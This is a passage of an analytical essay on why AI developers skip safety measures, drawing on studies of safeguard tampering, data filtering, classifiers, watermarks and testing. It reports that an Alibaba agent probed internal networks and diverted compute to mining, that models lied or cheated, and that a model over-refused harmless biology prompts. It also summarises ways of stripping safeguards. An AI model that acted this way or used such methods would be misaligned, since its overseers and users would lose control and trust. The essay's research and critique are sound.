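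Michie and colleagues also tested whether people could apply their categories consistently. Two of the researchers independently classified the parts of an English tobacco control strategy and agreed on 88% of them. This suggests that the categories are clear, but the researchers left it to later work to test whether they help people choose better remedies. The framework also describes individual behaviour, but in a company the people who want a measure may lack the authority to introduce it.

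### When one cause produces another

One objection to separating the causes is that they affect one another. Competition, for instance, may lower q, because competitors have a reason to want the danger to be small. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded the safety nonprofit LawZero, told Fortune (2026) that competition pushes companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to see their work as inherently beneficial. He said people then suppress thoughts that threaten this self-image.

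In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits to similar reasoning, writing that he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time so that he could keep doing the work he loved. His account is good evidence that an expert's interests can shape his beliefs. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the motive he describes is attachment to his research.

Experiments also suggest that people's interests influence their beliefs. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) cites one in which people played buyers or sellers and predicted a future price. Their predictions varied with what they stood to gain, even though they had a financial incentive to be accurate.

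Bénabou's mathematical model explains how denial could spread through a group. Each member can accept bad news, or ignore it and enjoy feeling hopeful for a while. If other members ignore the news and act in ways that make everyone worse off, accepting it means facing a larger loss, so denial becomes more tempting. By this logic, a developer whose rivals ignored a danger would have more reason to ignore it too. But Bénabou was not writing about AI, and when he wrote, nobody had formally studied this kind of thinking across a whole firm or market.

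Competition could also favour people who already underestimate risk, even if it changes no one's beliefs. Trout compares the AI race to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize. Similarly, the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

Even if competition affects beliefs, separating the two helps predict what would happen if competition eased. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. That is a claim about r, and if it is the whole explanation, binding a company's rivals should change its decision quickly. But if the race has also lowered q to 0.1%, the developer in the worked example will keep declining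 the filter until its beliefs change. A developer that dismissed the danger before it had serious rivals probably did not do so because of the race.

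## Disbelief that the risk is serious

People who play down the dangers of AI can hold different beliefs. Some think a catastrophe is impossible or very unlikely. Some think one is possible but distant. Some think the danger is real but the model in question is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Others expect someone else, usually a government, to prevent one. Each belief gives a developer a reason to skip some safety measures but not others.

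| Belief | Gives a reason to skip | Gives no reason to skip |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is impossible or very unlikely | Pause commitments, tests for loss of control, plans for superhuman AI | Weight security, incident reporting, filters against everyday abuse |
| It is possible but distant | Expensive safeguards against it today | Research, and tests that would show it coming closer |
| This model is too weak to cause it | Strict safeguards on this model | The tests that show the model is weak, repeated for each new one |
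| Others will prevent it | The developer's own safeguards and plans | Reporting, since a government cannot act on what it does not know |

Protecting model weights from theft can pay off even for a developer that sees no chance of catastrophe. Suppose the developer sees a 2% chance that a rival will steal its model, which would cost it $2 billion. Security that halves this chance reduces the expected loss by $20 million (2% × $2 billion × 50%), so it is worth buying for less than that. But the developer would have no reason to pay extra to keep out a terrorist group that wanted the model for an attack and would never compete with it.

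A developer can learn from reports of incidents at other companies even if it doesn't believe in any larger danger. The Future of Life Institute, for example, describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, which allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. But much of the benefit of a developer's own reports goes to others, so it may refuse to report for reasons other than disbelief.

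### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, argues that a system needs a "world model" that predicts the results of its actions before it can plan. He says it can build one only by learning from video, sound and other data that language model developers mostly ignore. Brown University (2026) reports that he sees language models as essentially a dead end and calls the industry's bet that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". If he is right, improving chatbots does not bring developers closer to building a machine that could take over the world.

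LeCun also thinks the warnings do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", and says they are depressing some high school students. In Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026), he attributes the warnings to chief executives' interest in making their products seem powerful. LeCun has an interest as well, since investors have put more than $1 billion into AMI Labs, the company he founded to pursue his alternative.

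LeCun's argument is about human-level intelligence, but a model can be dangerous without it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. A developer who shares LeCun's view therefore has a reason not to plan for superintelligence, but no reason to skip testing whether its models can hack. His view is also weak evidence about Meta's current decisions, because he no longer works there.

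Arthur Mensch still runs Mistral as chief executive, and his views might explain why the company leaves out known safety measures. In 2024 he said that he was a strong atheist and so did not believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs' obsession with AI*). In a February 2026 interview with Le Monde, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*, he called extreme risks "still science fiction" and said the warnings were mostly deliberate distractions. He argued that the real near-term danger was that AI assistants would influence how people think and vote, and that the companies with that power were the ones talking about extinction.

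Mensch does accept that AI can go wrong in less extreme ways. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to contain their AI agents because agents with many tools can do things nobody expects. Mistral supplies its business customers with systems for monitoring their agents. Mensch also accused some competitors of using the safety debate to cover up their negligence.

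These statements fit the Future of Life Institute's finding that Mistral's leaders play down frontier risk, at times dismiss it, and have not set out any strategy for keeping advanced AI under control. Disbelief in extinction could explain the missing strategy, but it does not explain the lack of a whistleblowing policy. Mensch's fear about elections would also be a good reason to publish tests of how far a model can sway opinion, yet Mistral received an F for risk assessment. The company also cannot rely for long on its models being weaker than its rivals' as a defence, since Mensch told CNBC that he expected the next one to close the gap "very significantly".

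### How common disbelief is among researchers

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, thinks few researchers fear human extinction from AI. Interviewed by Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and attributes the alarm to young people at AI companies, many of whom, he says, are not really engineers.

Many AI researchers do not dismiss the risk. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

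So outright disbelief was a minority position. However, most of the researchers invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The survey took place in 2023, before any of the models now in use. Its main question set no deadline, so a researcher who expected a catastrophe in a century could give the same answer as one who expected it within ten years. The results are therefore much better evidence against the belief that catastrophe is impossible than against the belief that it is distant.

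### Leaving prevention to governments

A developer can also take the danger seriously but think the state should deal with it. The Future of Life Institute criticises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for this attitude. It says that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI, and that the three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own efforts.

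Such deference is partly sensible, since a government can bind every company at once. But governments rely on developers for much of what they know about the models, so a company that expects the state to step in has more reason to test its models and report the results. It is also unclear what the companies really believe. A developer might defer because it trusts the government, because it has too few safety staff to do anything else, or because taking an independent position on national risks is politically awkward.

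### Exemption by classification

In practice, developers usually doubt the danger of a particular model, not of AI in general. They accept a rule for dangerous models and then decide that the model they want to release is not one of them. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, a spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model", though it outperformed some other current models at programming. A model's danger depends on what it can do, but "frontier" describes only its rank among models. As the frontier advances, a model can fall behind it and still be more capable than an older one that did get a system card.

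Gallagher describes a starker case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. She replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. This is a critic's account of xAI's reasoning, but if it is accurate, the company set aside its own numerical limit within days of publishing it.

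Developers can also dispute what triggers a rule. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. On this reading, OpenAI could omit the safeguards because it had not shown that the model had this ability, even though it admitted that it had no robust way to measure it.

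Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, without publishing new safety evaluations. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied. Google later said it had run further safety tests, so it may only have failed to publish them.

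Developers may classify a system's capabilities in the way that suits them without realising it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a slowdown that would be commercially devastating. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. His account suggests that a strict rule can encourage disbelief in the risk, because the more money a developer would lose by following the rule, the more it gains by deciding that the rule does not apply.

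### When a model really is too weak

Sometimes a developer is right that its model cannot cause a catastrophe. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic bases its argument about misalignment first on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

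METR's reviews of another risk, that models might automate research and development, show how a correct belief can rest on poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of this kind, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded METR.

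By November, METR had seen far more private data and still judged that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

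A belief that a model is too weak to pose a serious risk thus goes out of date, perhaps quickly. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A developer in this position can reasonably postpone an expensive safeguard, but not the tests that would show when the safeguard is needed.

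### Leaders who believe in the risk

Disbelief does not seem to be the main reason for leaving safety measures unused, since companies whose leaders say they fear AI also leave them unused. Elon Musk is the clearest example. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%, yet in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that his company xAI had a meaningful safety team. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In February 2026, he told a summit in India that true superintelligence could arrive within "a couple of years" and proposed an international body to coordinate AI. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, whose safeguards are disputed.

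Anthropic is a harder case because it does more than the others. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, said in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and that the company was trying its best. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to "pace" the frontier and warned that AI could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. By then Anthropic had given up its promise to pause on its own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among a critic's complaints, along with a second, weaker framework that Anthropic wrote to satisfy the law and that places no binding limits on how it uses models internally.

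Amodei replied that Anthropic had taken many safety measures at a high commercial cost, including strict filters on biology and support for California's safety law. He said the changes to its frameworks were necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a company can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. By that reasoning, believing that the danger is high can give a company a reason to reject a measure that would slow it down, as it can for Shlegeris's rushed reasonable developer.

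A person can also have a high estimate of long-term risk and think today's models are fairly safe. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger considered most current models pretty well aligned but was very worried about later ones. Someone who holds both beliefs can support a release this month and still fear the release of a much stronger model in three years.

LeCun and Mensch would say that these leaders are not really exceptions because their warnings are insincere. Marketing may explain some of what chief executives say, but it is a poor explanation for filters that make a product less useful to paying customers. Some employees have also quit over the danger. When Benton wrote about leaving Anthropic's safety team, he warned that humanity might not survive the transition to AI smarter than any human. Jordan is unimpressed by such resignations because he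 thinks these employees enjoy the attention and already have their stock options. That might explain an individual resignation, but not why so many researchers outside the companies gave similar warnings in the 2023 survey.

Developers can therefore leave safety measures unused even when they believe the risk is serious, unless nearly everyone at Anthropic who describes the danger is pretending. Whether disbelief alone prevents adoption depends on the measure. A developer that sees no chance of catastrophe will not accept a pause or plan for superhuman AI unless someone else forces it to. It still has commercial reasons to guard its weights and monitor its agents, and Mensch's company sells monitoring to its customers. If such a developer neglects even these measures, changing its mind about extinction would probably not be enough to make it adopt them.

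## Doubt that the measures work

OpenAI has developed a text watermark, a hidden pattern in word choice that would let a detector recognise ChatGPT's writing, but has not released it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company doubts that the pattern would survive "globalized tampering", such as running a document through a translation program. OpenAI also fears that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI because English is not their first language.

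A developer worried about tampering can think a watermark useless while accepting that people will use AI text to deceive others. In the earlier inequality, better evidence of danger would raise q (the probability of harm) but would not change e (the share of the risk that the measure removes).

The full argument against adopting a doubtful measure goes like this:

1. People can defeat the measure.
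2. A measure that people can defeat gives little protection.
3. It also makes the developer and the public overconfident.
4. So the measure is not worth adopting.

### Safeguards on open-weight models

Models learn to refuse dangerous requests late in their training, and further training can undo this. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 meant specific and convincing help. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, because a damaged model may be of little use to an attacker even if it agrees to everything. At least one attack produced a score above 0.74 on every model, including the five that had extra defences meant to make their safeguards more robust.

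Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of earlier defences. Research on these defences often reported that they could withstand thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but outside testers needed only several hundred steps to break the best of them.

The 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but larger size does not seem to give much protection. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reports in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that people have removed the safeguards from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. He adds that stripped models circulate on the same public sites as the originals, so most attackers don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. His organization put harmful requests to 27 models, two of them stripped. The stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, while 57% of responses across all 27 models were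 full refusals.

### Filtered training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents that seemed relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of documents, and the models trained on what was left did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

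The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (word fragments), over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. Retraining on harmless text did not weaken the effect of filtering either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

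But the filtered models still answered questions about dangerous topics well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complemented each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied such a passage.

The computing for ten thousand steps is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, provided the attacker had suitable data and knew how to use it. The paper's own experiment used models that learn patterns in proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models, especially the larger ones, worse at predictions about viruses. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the ability for about $80 or less.

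Newer methods may be harder to reverse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. When they removed whole documents, the difference was only about 30 times.

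In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained a model to be bad at medical text while it learned everything else. Undoing this took more than 20 times as much retraining text as undoing filtering alone. If the same ratio applied, the $100 estimate would rise to about $2,000, which many attackers could still afford. Finding the right data and the skill to use it is probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

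A model that contains no trace of the dangerous material may still not be hard to retrain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compares two mathematically equivalent versions of a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. After the same retraining, one scored 8.7 percentage points higher than the other on questions about hazardous biology. A developer therefore has to attack its own filtered model to find out how well it resists retraining.

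### Watermarks and tests

Unlike OpenAI, Google decided to put its SynthID watermark into both text and images. The Future of Life Institute describes Google's watermark protection as strong, but its comparison of developers gives no figures for how often a watermark survives editing. In June 2026 the text detector was open only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, so most people who received a suspicious document could not check it.

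OpenAI labels its images with metadata (information stored in the file) but admits that people can remove it by accident or on purpose. Chinese law requires visible labels and metadata on AI-generated content but makes a watermark in the content itself optional. These labels can inform honest users but will not stop someone who wants to deceive.

Safety tests are weak in a different way, because their results may not predict what a model does in use. When Hadley's group changed only the stated purpose of a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A developer that tested only the openly harmful version would have badly underestimated how often its model complies. Models also increasingly recognise tests and are becoming harder to monitor.

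A test may also measure the wrong thing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where random guessing would score 25%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.87 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a set of tests from Stanford, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Earlier in 2026, researchers had found that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, of which around 23,000 depicted children. The comparison is imperfect because HELM Safety tests text, and xAI had announced new restrictions on images in between. But anyone who took the score as a general measure of the product's safety would have missed its worst known failure.

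### How much protection a beatable measure gives

The premise that people can defeat these measures is largely true, but how much protection the measures still give depends on how they fail. Suppose a company has three layers of defence, such as a filter on what users type, a model trained to refuse and a filter on what the model writes, and each layer stops 80% of harmful attempts.

| How the layers fail | Harmful attempts that get through |
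|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 0.8% |
| 5% of attempts exploit a weakness common to all three, and failures are otherwise independent | 5.4% |
| One weakness defeats all three every time | 20% |

If three layers each let through 20% of attempts and fail independently, 0.8% of attempts get past all three (20% × 20% × 20%). If the same trick defeats all three, the second and third layers add nothing. In an intermediate case where 5.4% get through, nearly all the successful attempts use a weakness the layers share. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the total only to 5.1%, while repairing the weakness would bring it below 1%.

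To see how far real methods share weaknesses, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven ways of training or designing a model to behave well against seven conditions in which they might fail. Three of the cheapest methods, which rely on ratings from people, ratings from another AI, or supervision by a weaker system, shared five of the seven weaknesses. The comparison was theoretical and did not cover filters, so it gives no failure rate for the layers in the table. But it suggests that developers should check that failures are independent before multiplying failure rates together.

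Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that runs the model on its own servers can ban people who keep trying. A ban after five attempts cuts the chance to 4%. With only one of the three layers, it would be 67%. Nobody can ban the user of a downloaded model, and one person who removes its safeguards can share the result with everyone. The premise is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

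An imperfect measure can still be worth its cost. The developer in the earlier example expected to lose $100 million from accidents and could buy a filter for $20 million. Leaving competition aside, the filter would pay for itself if it removed more than a fifth of the risk. Many attackers are impatient or unskilled, so a filter that fails against experts could still remove that much.

### False confidence

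A weak measure can do harm if people trust it too much. If a filter halves the danger of each use and the developer responds by allowing more than twice as many dangerous uses, total risk rises. Poor measurement makes this mistake easier. In 15% of responses in Hadley's test, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. Counting those warnings as refusals would have raised the refusal rate from 57% to 72%.

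Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that companies make safety claims that their tools cannot support. They compare testing a language model with testing software. The number of possible paths through even a simple program grows exponentially, so nobody can test them all, and any claim about the untested paths rests on an assumption. In their view, companies make up for the missing evidence with announcements and research programmes that make their products seem safe enough to sell. Spelda and Stritecky want developers to improve their practices and open them to more people rather than give up on testing. Much of the false confidence would disappear if developers were honest about what a test can show.

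A reviewer for the AI Safety Index objected to relying mainly on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". A case at OpenAI illustrates the objection, although it did not involve interpretability. Before a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI staff reportedly flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police, because it saw no credible or imminent plan. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect, and later killed eight people.

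The staff had found the warning signs, but the response failed. Without any detection, OpenAI would have had nothing to respond to. As Segerie argued, partial measures also show developers what their other safeguards miss. During a training run at Alibaba, an experimental agent called ROME probed the company's internal networks and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. A firewall caught this activity before the research team noticed, and the researchers later published what had happened. The objection is a poor reason to go without detection, though it does show why developers shouldn't rely on detection alone.

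### Where the doubt is well founded

| Measure | Where the doubt is justified | What the measure can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training in open-weight models | Against anyone willing to use a stripped copy | Deter people who use the original |
| Filtered training data | Against attackers with the right data and skill | Keep the knowledge from everyone else, unless they supply it |
| Text watermarks | Against people who rewrite the text or use a model without a watermark | Identify text that people copy unchanged |
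| Filters on a hosted service | Against attackers who find a weakness common to every layer | Stop most attempts, especially if the company bans repeat offenders |
| Dangerous-capability tests | As proof that a model is safe | Show that a model is dangerous |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower channels | If managers ignore what they hear | Reveal failures that other measures missed |

### Telling doubt from pretext

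A developer that believes in the danger but sincerely doubts a measure should want a better one, so it should fund research if it can afford to. Anthropic does this for data filtering, since Rathi works there. OpenAI partly does it for watermarks, since it says it is studying alternatives. But OpenAI already uses image labels that it knows people can remove, so weakness against tampering cannot be its only objection to a text watermark. It may treat text differently because of the stigma it mentions, or because it fears losing customers who would rather hide their use of ChatGPT.

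A developer that rejects one measure because it sincerely doubts that it works should still adopt others that have better evidence or that attackers cannot remove. DeepSeek and Mistral published the weights of their leading models without tamper-resistant safeguards. They can reasonably defend this, because research has not produced a safeguard that reliably survives retraining. But that defence does not explain why neither company has a published whistleblowing policy, which retraining a model cannot remove.

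Researchers' willingness to publish disappointing results is a further sign of their sincerity. O'Brien and colleagues reported that they had trained models on false information about biological threats, expecting this to strengthen the filtering. It brought no convincing benefit and often increased what the filtered models appeared to know. Companies have been less forthcoming. In 2025 the same researchers noted that several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had judged the result. Hadley wrote in July 2026 that no major laboratory had said whether the safeguards on its newest and largest open-weight models could withstand attempts to remove them.

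Funding alternatives and publishing results are better tests of sincere doubt for rich companies than for poor ones. A small developer may sincerely doubt a measure but lack the money to improve it. A large developer can afford the research, though it may fund it partly for appearances. If a large company calls a safeguard useless but neither funds a replacement nor publishes results of its own, outsiders have little reason to believe that doubt is its real motive.

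## Direct cost and delay

A developer may accept that a danger is real and that a safeguard works, and still leave the safeguard out because its drawbacks are too great. It can require money, computing power or staff time, delay a release, make the model refuse harmless requests, or drive away users who dislike it. These drawbacks would exist even if the developer had no rivals.

| Measure | Main direct costs |
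|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Computing power, staff, wrongly refused requests |
| Training-data filtering | Staff, weaker knowledge of nearby harmless subjects |
| Weight security | Staff, equipment, slower research |
| Outside testing | Delay |
| Text watermark | Lost users, people wrongly accused of using AI |
| Safety framework or whistleblower policy | Staff time to write it, and more to follow it |

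### Filters

The best figures are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) found that these filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. The refusal rate for ordinary requests also rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. In an automated test, the system refused over 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards, up from 14% without the filters. A company that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would pay about $237 million more a year for this protection, so cost was a serious objection at the time.

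A year later, the filters needed far less computing, although the first change in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) increased the amount. The older design used one filter for what users typed and another for what the model wrote. Attackers could get past it by, for example, telling the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. A single filter that read both sides of the conversation together was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing than the pair.

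The researchers then had a small model read everything and pass only about 10% of traffic to a larger, more accurate one. The small model could raise many false alarms because an alarm led to a second check, not a refusal. Together with newer models and better engineering, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the single filter. The small model accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula that detects signs of harm in the numbers a chatbot already computes while it writes. In their example, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

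The final system used about a fortieth as much computation as the single filter and 3.5% as much as the older pair. If the older pair still added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add less than 1%.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the share of wrong refusals would be lower. The new design accounts for only part of the improvement on 0.38%, because the version of the older system that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison already refused only 0.073%.

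Biologists and security specialists may be affected much more than an average like this suggests, because their legitimate work resembles what the filters look for. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had broader safeguards, which the company tuned cautiously at launch. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, and customers complained that the model refused harmless questions. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced an update that reduced biology-related "fallbacks", in which the system switches to a less capable model, by about 85% in testing. Much of the original inconvenience therefore came from the cautious settings and was avoidable. But responding to a new threat can also add inconvenience. Anthropic acknowledged that a new cybersecurity filter for Fable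 5 flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

Building filters also takes skilled people. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from several other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. Another company could copy the published design without repeating the research, but it would have to train a probe for its own model.

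### Training data and weight security

Filtering training data takes little computation. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training computation on it. They saved computation in much the same way as Cunningham and colleagues, by clearing most documents with a list of suspicious terms and running a more demanding classifier only on the rest. For a training run that cost $100 million, 1% would be $1 million.

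The share should be even smaller for larger models, because the cost of filtering grows with the amount of text, while the cost of training grows with the amount of text multiplied by model size. A developer doesn't need to be rich to work on such filters. O'Brien and colleagues developed theirs partly on processors that a cloud company had donated to EleutherAI, a nonprofit. The timing of the decision matters much more, because a developer that decides to filter after training has to train the model again.

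Weight security has no single price, because it depends on whom the developer wants to keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
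| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking groups |
| 5 | Those groups' top-priority operations |

The lower levels are mostly precautions that careful software companies already take. At higher levels, a developer has to restrict which employees and machines can reach the weights, which can slow its research. RAND thought that level 5 would require new technology and probably government help. Cost is therefore a reasonable explanation for not reaching level 5, but a weak one for not reaching level 2.

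### Time for testing

Outside testing need not cost much. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their filters and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Even if every participant had earned the maximum, the rewards would have totaled about $6 million. Delay can cost far more. If a new model would bring in an extra $200 million a month, each week of waiting would cost the developer nearly $50 million.

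OpenAI reduced the delay from safety testing by giving testers less time. Criddle (2025), in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that staff and outside groups had only days to assess the company's latest models, compared with several months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that they had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI said that it had made its process more efficient, partly by automating tests.

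OpenAI's release schedule in 2026 left little room for a return to six months of testing. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned another for October. These dates do not show how long testers had with each model, but six months of testing for the October model would have had to start around April.

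The tests of Anthropic's filters suggest what a short test can miss. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking Cunningham and colleagues' final system and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. On the earlier single filter, they needed 100 hours to find an attack that worked on all eight test questions. A tester with three working days would probably have missed both. But 20 full-time testers could complete 1,736 hours in just over two weeks, so a developer can avoid some of the delay by paying for more testers.

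### OpenAI's text watermark

OpenAI's text watermark shows how hard it can be to tell which drawback of a safety measure matters to a developer. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a working watermarking method but had not released it. The Decoder reported that the method was 99.9% effective given enough text and did not affect the quality of the writing.

Willison (2024) quotes the newspaper's account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. People worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. But 69% of ChatGPT users thought such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not.

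OpenAI gave other reasons in a 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. It said it had put images and sound first because they seemed riskier, and that the watermark survived paraphrasing but not heavier tampering. It also worried about the stigma for people who write in a second language and the number of false alarms across a large volume of text. TechSpot thought the 30% of users were probably the main reason.

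That figure is only a rough upper limit on this part of the direct cost, because the survey question assumed a rival without a watermark. Some of those users might have left even if every chatbot had one, such as students who would rather write an essay themselves than get caught. Others would have left only because they could switch to the rival, and the survey did not separate the two groups.

Watermarking AI-generated text takes very little extra computing or time. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a model often chooses at random between several suitable words, and a watermark replaces the usual source of randomness with a secret key. Somebody with the key can later check whether the choices fit the pattern. This produces no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed. When Google tried a watermark on some of its Gemini traffic, users' ratings showed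 no significant difference. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, also concluded that marking AI text takes little computing compared with generating it and does not significantly reduce its quality.

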